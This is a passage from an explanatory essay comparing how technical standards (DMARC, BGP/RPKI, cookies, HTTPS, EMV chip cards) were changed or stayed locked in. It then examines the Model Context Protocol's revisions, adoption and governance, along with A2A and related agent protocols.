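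Engineers have since added three checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC links these checks to the sender address the reader sees. According to the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, DMARC also lets the domain's owner state how receivers should handle mail that fails and ask them for reports.

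None of this requires replacing SMTP, so adoption was easy to start, but the first organisations to adopt it gained little. A bank that published its records protected only the customers whose mail providers checked them. A provider that refused all unauthenticated mail would have lost much legitimate mail, and its users would probably have blamed the provider. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites earlier surveys in which only 47% and 54% of the domains of the million most popular websites had published an SPF list.

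The largest mail providers ended the wait by requiring senders to authenticate their mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail began requiring at least some authentication in 2022, and that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%. It also announced, with Yahoo's support, that from February 2024 anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them properly. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer mail services in May 2025, according to dmarcian, which sells DMARC services. In November 2025, Google started rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules. The big providers were enforcing DMARC before it joined the IETF's standards track on May 20, 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

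According to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. If both numbers describe the same drop, more than 140 billion such messages still arrived.

The rules also have gaps. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, they cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to the business accounts that companies rent from Google. A domain's owner can satisfy the DMARC requirement with a policy of "none", without asking receivers to block forgeries. A fraudster can also register a new domain and authenticate mail from it.

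### The day YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Engineers sketched BGP in 1989 as a quick way to keep a growing internet connected. It let any network announce a route to any address without proof, which gave every network some power over other networks' traffic. The danger was obvious by April 1997, when a small American provider accidentally announced routes to much of the internet and attracted far more traffic than it could carry.

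Chan and colleagues use BGP as their example of lock-in and illustrate its flaw with an outage on February 24, 2008. Pakistan's government had ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, points out that the obvious way to do this was to filter out YouTube's addresses. Pakistan Telecom instead set up its own machines at those addresses, and the route to them spread abroad.

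RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, from the organisation that registers internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs what happened next (times are UTC):

1. YouTube normally announced a single route to a block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 of them, including the three that YouTube's website used.
2. PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, passed the announcement on. Routers prefer the route to the smallest block that contains an address, so they started sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The route took about two minutes to spread as far as it ever did.
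3. At 20:07, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses. Routers now had two equally specific routes and typically chose the shorter path, so Pakistan Telecom kept part of the traffic.
4. At 20:18, YouTube announced two blocks of 128 addresses. These routes won wherever they arrived, but relatively few networks carried them.
5. At 21:01, PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes, which ended the hijacking.

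YouTube had done nothing wrong and could not end the outage alone. PCCW could have prevented it with existing technology. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* argued at the time that a provider can and should limit which announcements it accepts from a customer. But filtering takes work, and when PCCW didn't do it, YouTube and its users suffered.

Several proposals for adding cryptography to BGP existed in 2008, but CircleID noted that they might require too much processing power from routers. Networks eventually adopted a lighter method, which Kentik, a network monitoring company, describes in two steps. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce those addresses, and other networks then reject announcements that contradict the record. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains that networks run separate software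 to fetch and validate the records, so the router only has to use the results. If YouTube had published a record and PCCW had checked it, PCCW would not have passed on the false route.

Both steps require someone to do work that benefits others. A record protects its owner only if other networks check it, and a network that checks records mostly protects other people's addresses. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that records came to cover most routes for IPv4, the older of the two types of internet address, on May 1, 2024, sixteen years after the YouTube outage. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of IPv4 routes had a valid record in February 2026, up about six percentage points in a year. At that rate, covering the rest would take more than six years.

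Adoption doesn't always move at that rate, though. Kentik reports that networks in China, previously the largest holdout, created records for the vast majority of their routes within weeks. Progress elsewhere is uneven, and Gouda, Fontugne and Testart found in *ru-RPKI-ready* that some of the most important organisations face significant barriers.

Even full coverage would leave a large security gap, because the records confirm only which network a route should end at. An attacker can still falsely claim to be a stop on the way there. A newer type of record lists each network's legitimate providers, which makes such claims easier to detect. Early in 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published one, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

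### Cookies from companies the user never visited

Netscape, which made the leading early web browser, created the cookie in 1994 so a website could remember a visitor's shopping basket. But a web page often includes material from other companies' servers, such as advertisements, and browsers let those servers set cookies too.

Suppose someone looks at dishwasher pumps in an online shop, and the page contains an advertisement from an ad network. The network's server sends the browser a cookie with the number 7041. Later the same person opens a news site that carries another of the network's advertisements. The browser sends 7041 back, so the network can tell that the person reading the news was looking at pumps. A network with advertisements on thousands of sites can follow people across much of the web. The early browser developers had not planned this when they applied the same cookie rule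 to every server that supplied part of a page.

In February 1997 the IETF published a cookie standard that required browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user chose otherwise. Advertising companies objected, and Netscape and Microsoft, which made nearly all the browsers in use, kept allowing them by default. The IETF tried again in 2000 with little more success. Its 2011 standard described what browsers actually did and left the decision on third-party cookies to the browser makers, who already had that authority because they shipped the default.

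Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox now restrict third-party cookies by default. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, owns Chrome, the most widely used browser. In January 2020 it said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years, once it had developed replacements under the name Privacy Sandbox. Campaigners warned that one of these, FLoC, would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting (Fortune, 2024). Google replaced FLoC with Topics, in which Chrome itself would record users' interests and supply them to advertisers.

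Removing third-party cookies would have helped privacy, but it also threatened competition. Rival ad networks need these cookies to learn whether someone who saw an ad later bought the product. Google would still have known a great deal from searches, YouTube and logged-in users. Advertisers might then have moved their budgets to Google because it could prove that its ads worked, even if rivals' ads worked just as well. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) objected to the plan and secured formal commitments from Google.

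Google postponed the removal three times. It told advertisers that its early 2025 date depended on resolving the CMA's remaining concerns. In July 2024 it gave up on removing the cookies and proposed to let users choose. In April 2025 it decided not to show a new prompt, so users who want to block the cookies must find the setting themselves. *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers. That October, Google retired most of the replacements, including Topics, partly because few companies had adopted them (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems while the cookies still worked.

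### Encrypting the web

Browser makers had much more success with encryption. The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages as plain text, which was simple and suited the slow computers of the early 1990s. Plain text also let whoever ran a network along the way, such as a café or an internet provider, read or change a page.

Netscape introduced HTTPS, an encrypted version of HTTP, in the mid-1990s. For years most sites used it only for payments and passwords, because certificates cost money and encryption slowed servers down. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep showed the risk by letting anyone on a café's open Wi-Fi take over other customers' social media accounts in a few clicks. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed how much data governments collected from network traffic.

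Several organisations then made HTTPS cheaper to adopt and gave sites reasons to stop using HTTP. In 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate issuer, started providing free certificates automatically in late 2015. Browsers stopped giving unencrypted sites access to some features, such as the user's location, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled all unencrypted sites "Not secure". In Firefox's usage data, about 40% of page loads were encrypted at the end of 2015, half by early 2017 and around 80% by 2020. Today the figure for Chrome is well above 90%.

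A site that adopted HTTPS protected its visitors the same day, whatever other sites did. Browsers had supported HTTPS for years, so they needed no update. News sites often had to wait until their advertising suppliers could also send encrypted content. But the suppliers could still sell advertisements on encrypted pages, so they had much less reason to fight HTTPS than the loss of their cookies.

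### Who pays for a counterfeit card?

Before cards had magnetic stripes, card companies sent shops a monthly list of bad account numbers, and clerks checked each customer's card against it. Hyman (2026), in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes*, describes how the stripe, largely an IBM invention of the early 1960s, let a terminal read the card and request approval immediately. This moved the decision from the clerk to the bank that had issued the card.

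The data on a card's magnetic stripe is unencrypted and stays the same for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a different code for each purchase. French banks launched chip cards in 1986, according to *EMV at 10*, a review in the trade magazine *Digital Transactions*, and most of the world switched over the following decades. Criminals moved to the United States, which hadn't switched. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) reports that the country had about a quarter of the world's card payments by volume but about half of the losses from card fraud.

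American shops would have had to pay for new terminals, while banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards used in stores. Suppose a terminal costs a shop $600, and criminals make $400 of purchases there each year with counterfeit cards. If the bank covers those losses, the shop spends $600 and saves nothing.

Between August 2011 and the end of 2012, the big card networks announced a rule that would take effect on October 1, 2015. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no chip terminal, the shop would bear the loss from a counterfeit card. In the reverse case, the bank would bear it. If both or neither had the technology, the old rules would apply. In the example, the shop without a terminal now loses $400 a year, so buying one pays for itself in eighteen months.

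The rule worked without requiring anyone to buy a terminal. Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards* reports that the share of in-person US card payments using a chip rose from 1.98% at the end of 2015 to 18.61% a year later. Digital Transactions reported a share of 53.5% in 2018, and by 2024 it was about 93.5%. According to the same magazine's review, the industry spent $10.5 billion on preparations in 2015, most of it by merchants. The Congressional Research Service had reported an expected cost of at least $6 billion for the whole transition. Testing some checkout systems took up to six months, and sales agents frightened merchants into expensive leases by telling them that the card networks required a new terminal.

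Chips did less for security than this spread suggests. In a 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Fumiko Hayashi found mixed results for debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7. In France and Australia, the figure for credit and debit cards together was around a tenth of a cent. Hayashi's network figures exclude credit cards and end in 2021, but they are better evidence than the impression of one analyst quoted in the review, who credits the rule with the "rapid near-elimination" of counterfeit card fraud.

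One likely reason for the difference is that American cards kept the stripe alongside the chip. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead. American banks also did not adopt the PINs that many other countries had introduced with chips, and losses from lost or stolen debit cards nearly tripled on networks of the Visa and Mastercard type. By 2021, merchants on those networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud, and banks were losing 4.3 cents.

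Mastercard is only now retiring the magnetic stripe. Hyman reports that US banks can leave it off new cards from 2027, and that no Mastercard credit or debit card will have one by 2033, eighteen years after the rule took effect. Card terminals in most countries will not need stripe readers from April 2029, but those in the US still will.

### The six cases compared

| | Original choice and its reason | Who gained authority | Fault known by | What change required | Position in 2026 |
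|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | NCP, designed for a single network | The Defense Department | 1973 | New software on about 200 computers, with a deadline | Complete since 1983 |
| HTTPS | Plain-text pages, for simplicity and speed | Network operators, who could read and alter pages | Mid-1990s | Free certificates and browser warnings | Well over 90% of pages loaded in Chrome |
| Chip cards (US) | Magnetic stripe, for quick electronic approval | The banks that issue cards | 1980s | Billions of dollars of equipment, and a new rule on losses | Chips used for over 90% of in-person payments; stripes remain |
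| Email | Any sender address, for simplicity | Senders | 1990s | Three added checks, then enforcement by large mail providers | Required of bulk senders to personal Gmail accounts |
| Routing | Unverified routes, for quick growth | Every network, over other networks' traffic | 1997 | Signed records, and thousands of networks to check them | About 60% of IPv4 routes have valid records |
| Third-party cookies | One cookie rule for every server that supplied part of a page | Advertising networks | 1997 | A new default in Chrome, and another way to measure advertising | Chrome still allows them by default |

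Whether the first two changes were fast depends on when one starts counting. TCP/IP took ten years from the start of work in 1973, and HTTPS was about twenty years old before most page loads used it. Chip cards were also fast if one counts from the start of enforcement. Their share of payments grew by more than 50 percentage points in the three years after the new rule took effect, a larger gain than HTTPS made in Firefox over the same three years. Most of the delay with chip cards came before anyone penalized staying with the old system, and the same seems true of email.

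These six cases can show that a condition wasn't necessary or wasn't enough, but they cannot prove which conditions make a change fast. Each of five conditions can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most six of them. On the ARPANET, several helpful conditions occurred together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The cases are also famous, and standards that engineers replaced quietly, or that nobody tried to replace, are easy to overlook because less has been written about them.

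### Which conditions made a difference?

The ARPANET was easier to change because it had few enough computers for Postel to count. Much larger systems have changed too, as HTTPS spread across millions of websites and chip readers across millions of shops.

Every replacement could run alongside the system it replaced, so compatibility doesn't explain why some changes were fast and others slow either. It probably helped each change begin, but it can also stop a change from finishing, because attackers keep using whatever remains of the old system, as they do with the magnetic stripe. The ARPANET's planners avoided this by scheduling the relays to shut down on the same day as NCP. Google never reached the shutdown stage with cookies, and its replacements had few users while cookies still worked.

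The benefit to early adopters explains more. A website gained from HTTPS immediately, while a bank that published email records or a network that published routing records benefited only once others checked them. The two shops in Farrell and Saloner's model had much the same problem, since each waited to see what the other would do. The first ARPANET computers to run only TCP/IP also gained little, and they needed relays to reach most of the others. But the deadline made up for that, because everyone knew the rest would have to switch too.

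The power to compel therefore looks more important. The Defense Department could cut off any computer that didn't convert, the card networks could rewrite the rules that banks and shops had accepted, and Google could reject mail sent to Gmail. Nobody has that power over internet routing as a whole, and a network that never checks a record stays connected. China's sudden progress suggests that adoption can be quick where somebody can coordinate most of a country's networks, although Kentik's figures don't show who did so or how.

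Google could have changed Chrome's default on third-party cookies for billions of people with one update, but having that power was not enough. It had a financial reason to be careful, since websites that sell advertising through Google also used the cookies. A regulator was also watching, because Google stood to gain from removing the cookies. Apple had less of this problem with Safari because it sold far less advertising.

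The chip card rule worked without an outright order because it put the losses on whoever could have prevented them. Google's email rules work similarly, since a company that doesn't follow them can find that its newsletters no longer arrive. Routing has no general rule of this kind. Pakistan Telecom made the mistake and PCCW could have caught it, but YouTube suffered the harm. A rule that made providers pay for false routes they pass on might considerably speed up the adoption of route checking. But somebody would have to write and enforce it across many countries, and it is again unclear who could compel providers to comply.

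Deciding well who should bear losses is also harder than it looks from the card example. A large retailer could buy chip terminals in bulk and test them early. A small shop had less money and fewer choices but faced the same deadline, and had to pay for counterfeit-card fraud if it was late. Gas stations, which had to work on every pump to replace their card readers, got about five extra years.

### What the enforcer gained

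Whoever enforced one of these changes usually gained authority. According to its FAQ, Google permanently treats a domain as a bulk sender once the domain has sent close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. If recipients report 0.3% or more of a bulk sender's mail as spam, Google won't help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that for seven consecutive days. A newsletter publisher can use any mail software, but it can hardly avoid sending to Gmail users. The card networks moved billions of dollars of equipment costs onto merchants without needing the merchants to agree to the new rule.

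HTTPS took power from the companies that carry web traffic and gave more to browser makers, who decide which certificate issuers their browsers trust. In 2017 Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, because it had repeatedly issued certificates improperly. Sites that used Symantec certificates had to replace them or lose visitors when browsers showed a full-page warning. The decision was probably right, and no court or regulator had to approve it.

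Even route verification, which nobody enforces centrally, created a new point of control. In January 2024 a hacker got into the Spanish provider Orange España's account at RIPE NCC, which had the password "ripeadmin", and altered the company's routing records. Other networks that checked the records then rejected many of Orange's genuine routes because they no longer matched. In a conference presentation, Kentik (2025) called it the first use of route verification to cause an outage. A stolen password or a registry's own mistake can do more damage as more networks check the records.

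Google's plan for cookies would have moved authority in the same way. Advertising networks would have lost the ability to track users across websites, while Chrome would have held a record of each user's interests and Google would have decided how much of it to share. People who disliked the ad networks' tracking could reasonably have preferred this, since one company watched by a regulator may be easier to hold to account than hundreds of firms that few users have heard of. But the plan would also have strengthened the company that already sold the most advertising.

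## How far have agent protocols already set, and who can change them?

The youngest of those six designs, the cookie, dates from 1994. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is two years old, and its maintainers have already made one change that older software can't process. The response to that change gives an early idea of how hard it will be to revise agent protocols.

### Who does what in MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that developers would no longer have to build a separate connection between every AI application and every service. Connecting ten applications to a hundred services that way takes a thousand connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only its own MCP software, or 110 pieces in total.

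The protocol has three parts. The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The server is a program that offers tools or data, and the client is a component inside the host that talks to one server. Suppose Maria connects her agent to a bookkeeping service that runs an MCP server:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
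3. The host adds these descriptions to the model's input.
4. When the model proposes a tool call, the host decides whether to ask Maria, and the client then sends the call to the server.
5. The server does the work and returns the result.

The bookkeeping company therefore writes the text the model uses to choose a tool. A company that wants more business could describe its tool as the best for any question about money. It can also mark the tool as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol blog calls these marks hints. A dishonest company could mark a tool that deletes invoices as read-only, so the specification tells hosts not to rely on the marks unless they trust the server.

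The host has more power than the server. The host's developer decides which servers Maria can connect, whether she sees their descriptions and which calls need her approval. A server, such as the connector to her bank, normally has access only to the calls it receives.

The specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before they use a tool, but states that the protocol can't enforce this. No standard message proves that the host asked, so the bookkeeping company can't tell a call that Maria approved from one that the host let through on its own.

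Maria would also have trouble checking what she had connected. MCP's official registry lists servers, but *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. Someone has to connect to a server to learn what its tools do, and reconnect later to see whether their descriptions have changed.

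### Five versions in twenty months

Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers had in mind one application talking to a server program on the same computer. The first version had no rules on authorisation. Once companies began offering servers over the internet, the maintainers added OAuth and then revised how MCP used it in each later version.

The table's last column shows how many servers offered each version when Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested them in November 2026 (*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, 2026). The figures add up to more than the number of servers because 123 supported both the July 2026 version and an older one.

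| Version | Main changes | Authorisation | Servers offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tools, data and prompts, mostly on the user's computer | None in the specification | 17 |
| March 2025 | A new way to reach remote servers | OAuth, with the MCP server often issuing its own tokens | 103 |
| June 2025 | Servers can ask the user for missing information | A separate authorisation server; tokens name their recipient | 65 |
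| November 2025 | Long-running tasks, as an experiment | An application can identify itself by a web page about it | 338 |
| July 2026 | Stateless requests, extensions, a deprecation policy | Stricter checks; anonymous registration on its way out | 149 |

Before July 2026, a client and a server began with a handshake in which they agreed on a version and listed their features. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. A service running on several machines had to send each client back to the machine that held its session, or keep all the sessions in a shared store.

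The July version is stateless, which means every request contains what a server needs to handle it, so any of the three machines can answer. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, a shopping server can still keep track of a basket by giving it a number, which the model includes in its next call. But developers have to build more of this themselves. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) notes that the new design leaves stored data, repeated requests and monitoring to other parts of the system.

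Some of the July changes also move authority. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client, so it can't interrupt Maria when her client hasn't asked it for anything. Each request includes the tool's name in a header, where a company's gateway can read it without opening the whole message. An employer could use this to block every call to a tool that deletes invoices. The protocol will eventually drop sampling, which lets servers use the host's model, so servers will have to pay for their own.

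The maintainers also plan to remove dynamic client registration, which South criticised for creating anonymous clients. Its replacement requires developers to publish a description of their application at a web address. A bank can then see which domain hosts an application's description and more easily reject applications from domains it doesn't know.

A new deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between the maintainers' decision to phase out a feature and its removal. New features can begin as extensions, which developers can choose to adopt. The maintainers wrote that they don't intend breaking changes to become the norm.

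### How many servers have moved?

MCP was already widely used when this change arrived. In its July announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the ready-made code that most developers use. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same kit again whenever they rebuild a program. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times January's level, but doesn't give the total for either month.

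The registry is growing fast too. *Same Name, Different Server* counted 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Wang and colleagues found 49,562 records in late October. The two counts may follow slightly different rules, but 581 of the 991 sampled entries with a known history had joined since late August, which is about the share a doubling would produce.

Much of this use is experimental. Forkast describes a July survey of 100 senior engineers at British and American companies, 41% of whom had MCP in production. Yet 86% of the use they reported was experiments or local development, and only 5% was governed, enterprise-wide production. Experiments are easy to rebuild or abandon, so MCP's users are probably less committed to it than the download figures suggest.

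Wang and colleagues measured how many servers had moved to the July version by testing 1,000 remote servers drawn at random from the registry. On October 24 and again on November 24, they sent each server one request that only the new version understands and another that begins the old handshake. Among the servers whose version they could determine, 79.7% answered only the old handshake in October and 72.9% in November. An earlier study by Sunkavalli, which they cite, had found the new version on 3 of 188 servers four weeks after its release.

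Part of the fall between October and November came from old servers that stopped responding. Of the 422 servers that supported only old versions in October and whose version was visible in both months, 27 (6.4%) had added the new version by November. Sixteen of those 27 were under a single domain, and without that domain the share was 2.7%. If 6.4% of the remaining servers added the new version each month, half would have it after about ten months. At 2.7%, that would take just over two years. These are rough estimates from a single month, but they don't suggest that the old versions will disappear quickly.

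The sample may make the change look slower than it is for most users. It gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as GitHub's server, and it lacks version data for most servers that require a login, which probably include many of the busiest. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Cloudflare's servers ran the new version from the first day and GitHub has adapted its server to it. The share of traffic on the new version could therefore be much higher than the share of servers.

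Still, some developers are joining on the old version. At least 80 of the 499 old-only servers in the October sample must have entered the registry four weeks or more after the new version came out. This minimum assumes that every older entry in the sample was old-only.

Owners of old servers lose little by waiting to upgrade. The main development kits support both versions, so most old servers keep working with new applications. Without that support, old servers and new applications can't communicate, as Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* warns. *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026) advises anyone with a public server to keep the old version switched on, because older applications fail without it. Application developers also keep it on so that their applications work with old servers. The specification sets no date for retiring old versions,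 and the twelve-month rule covers individual features, not whole versions.

MCP had already been through a smaller case of this. The March 2025 version replaced the original method of reaching remote servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 95 of 341 client applications supported the replacement by that August. It also classed more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned. Projects that nobody maintains will not move to a new version, however easy that is, and little may be lost if new applications eventually stop supporting them.

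Old protocol versions matter for security because a server that accepts both old and new versions lets anyone, including an attacker, choose the old version's weaker authorisation rules. American chip cards had a similar weakness because they kept the magnetic stripe.

### New messages, old roles

The July release shows that MCP's maintainers could still change a basic part of the protocol, though other parts may be harder to change. Twenty months after MCP launched, they removed the exchange that began every connection. They fixed the text in May, gave developers ten weeks to test it and published on the planned day. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all publicly welcomed the release.

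But the release did not change the basic division of roles. The server still describes its own tools, the host controls consent, and the server can't check whether the user approved a call. The companies that run servers at scale had asked for stateless operation because it would save them money and trouble. The release mostly showed that MCP could change when nearly everyone with power over it wanted the change, which few people had doubted.

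The survival of MCP's roles does not prove that the protocol is locked in. As Liebowitz and Margolis would point out, an arrangement may last because nobody has found a better one. A tool's maker knows it best and so is well placed to describe it, and the host is the obvious place to ask for consent because it has the user's attention. Better evidence of lock-in would be a change that many users wanted but couldn't get, even though its benefits would outweigh the expense and effort of making it.

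Authorisation may be such a case. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, MCP's current rules assume "a person with a browser at consent time". An agent that works overnight, or hands part of its task to another agent, doesn't fit that assumption, and many servers use pasted keys and long-lived tokens instead. The maintainers plan to add agent identities and narrower delegated permissions, and to coordinate the work with the IETF. They have postponed the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and plan to have the text mostly settled by mid-January.

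That is only a delay, and the maintainers want this change. A harder test would be requiring hosts to send a signed record with each call showing whether the user had approved it. Maria's bookkeeping company could then refuse unapproved calls, and she would have evidence in a dispute. Host developers, some of whom employ MCP's maintainers, would have to show their approval screens more often or admit that they hadn't.

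### Agent2Agent and the other protocols

In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between independent agents. An agent publishes an "agent card", which describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends the first agent a task and receives the result.

If Maria's agent prepares a tax return itself through MCP, its host can see each tool call and stop any of them. If the agent instead uses A2A to hand the task to her accountant's agent, the host can see the handover and perhaps some progress reports, but not the other agent's tools or reasoning. This privacy protects the accountant's methods and other clients' data. But Maria's approval settings no longer apply after the handover, because the operator of the accountant's agent decides which of its calls need approval.

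A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed agent cards. A signature can show that the accountant's firm published the card, but not that the agent is competent at tax work.

Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, its operating system's assistant, to agents inside apps. Tencent is adopting it in WeChat so that phone assistants can start messages and calls. Meta shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp, whereas Tencent is letting them into WeChat through a protocol that both sides chose. Access is still Tencent's decision, which it could presumably reverse.

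MCP and A2A overlap in practice. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) gives the usual description, that they complement each other, with MCP for tools and A2A for agents. But a developer can present a whole agent as a single MCP tool, and MCP's Tasks extension lets a server work on a request for hours and return the result later. The MCP roadmap also includes ways for a server to notify a client when work is finished. If these features become good enough, some developers may not use A2A.

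So far, direct rivals have tended to merge. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol became part of A2A in August 2025. Cisco started AGNTCY, which also helps agents find and talk to each other, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. Other protocols build on these or work alongside them. Google's payment protocol, AP2, can use A2A to carry its messages. WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both MCP and A2A, had ten projects, including one contributed by OpenAI that provides a common interface to different companies' models (EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*, 2026).

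### Could agents translate for themselves?

Arthur and David wrote about machines and typists that couldn't adapt by writing code. An agent, however, can read the documentation for an unfamiliar format and write a program to convert it, so agents may not need to agree on a protocol in advance.

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) makes this argument. In its system, Agora, two agents begin in plain language. If they often exchange the same kind of message, they agree on a written format, and a model writes code to handle it. The code then handles the routine messages, and the agents use the models only when something unusual comes up. In a demonstration with 100 agents and 1,000 requests, Agora cost $7.67 in model fees, compared with $36.23 when the agents used plain language throughout.

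The saving shows that agents can agree on formats without a committee. But the researchers set up all the agents, and none had a reason to refuse or mislead another.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-based Interoperability* (Falcão et al., 2025) tested how accurately 13 openly available models could convert farm data from one system's format to another's. On three versions of the task, the best model was right at least 99% of the time when it converted the data directly. The fourth version also required converting units. Every model failed it when converting the data directly, but the best one succeeded about 75% of the time when it wrote a program to do the conversion. Current models would probably do better, but a payment agent could make a similar mistake. A price with tax looks the same as a price without it, and an agent that confuses the two could get every invoice wrong.

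Easy translation would weaken the network effect and reduce the work of rewriting software. MCP's maintainers plan to test whether they can generate a development kit and its examples from the specification, partly with AI models, instead of maintaining them by hand.

Translating between protocols does less to change who has authority. If a shop's format has no field for paid placement, an adapter can't supply that information, because the shop never sent it. Maria's bank won't accept a token issued for another service just because an adapter has rewritten it in the right format. An adapter can hold credentials for both systems, but then Maria has to trust its operator. An adapter also can't add an unknown agent to Cloudflare's list or sign a connector's contract with the bank.

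So AI may well make formats easy to replace while leaving permissions about as hard to change as before. Replacing a format also seems to depend on someone caring enough to install the update. In the MCP figures, most of the old servers haven't moved, even though official kits already do much of the translating.

### Who decides what goes into MCP?

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the project works in public, but a few people make the final decision. The MCP governance page lists six Core Maintainers, who vote on proposals, and two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision. The page calls the Lead Maintainer role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title common in open source projects.

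The Lead Maintainers also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to these rules, and the change then needs the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Even if all the other contributors wanted to abolish the veto, they couldn't put it to a vote unless a Lead Maintainer proposed it.

This isn't unusual, and it has advantages. A committee on which every large company had a veto might never have agreed to drop the handshake. MCP reserves no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their positions if they change jobs. But their employers pay for much of their time. Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol, and Paul Carleton work for Anthropic; Nick Cooper works for OpenAI; and Clare Liguori, who joined the Core Maintainers in April 2026, works for Amazon (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Representatives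 of users, small shops and consumer groups have no guaranteed place.

### What a foundation membership buys

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation. MCP kept the maintainer hierarchy it had adopted in July 2025, when Anthropic still owned the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation. Its membership page lists eight Platinum places, all taken, which cost $350,000 each and come with a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size. Universities, nonprofits and public bodies can join free as Associates but have no vote. The foundation had 305 members by October 22, 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

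Each Platinum member also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join, as Nalley (2026), an Amazon employee who chairs the board, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. Working groups on subjects such as identity and agentic commerce are open to every level of membership, but some paying members found it hard to get involved. Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's site, that the route to contributing "stayed foggy".

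The day after the launch, a participant on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, called this "a pay for access model". Another participant replied in *Re: Agentic AI Foundation* (Cornejo, 2025) that W3C also charges fees, mostly to pay its staff. Both have a point. Platinum membership buys influence over which projects the foundation accepts, what it spends and which problems it treats as urgent, but it doesn't buy a vote on MCP's text, so a member can't order a new field. Companies that can afford $350,000 can also afford to pay engineers to work on the specification.

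### Other places where the rules get written

| | Who can take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
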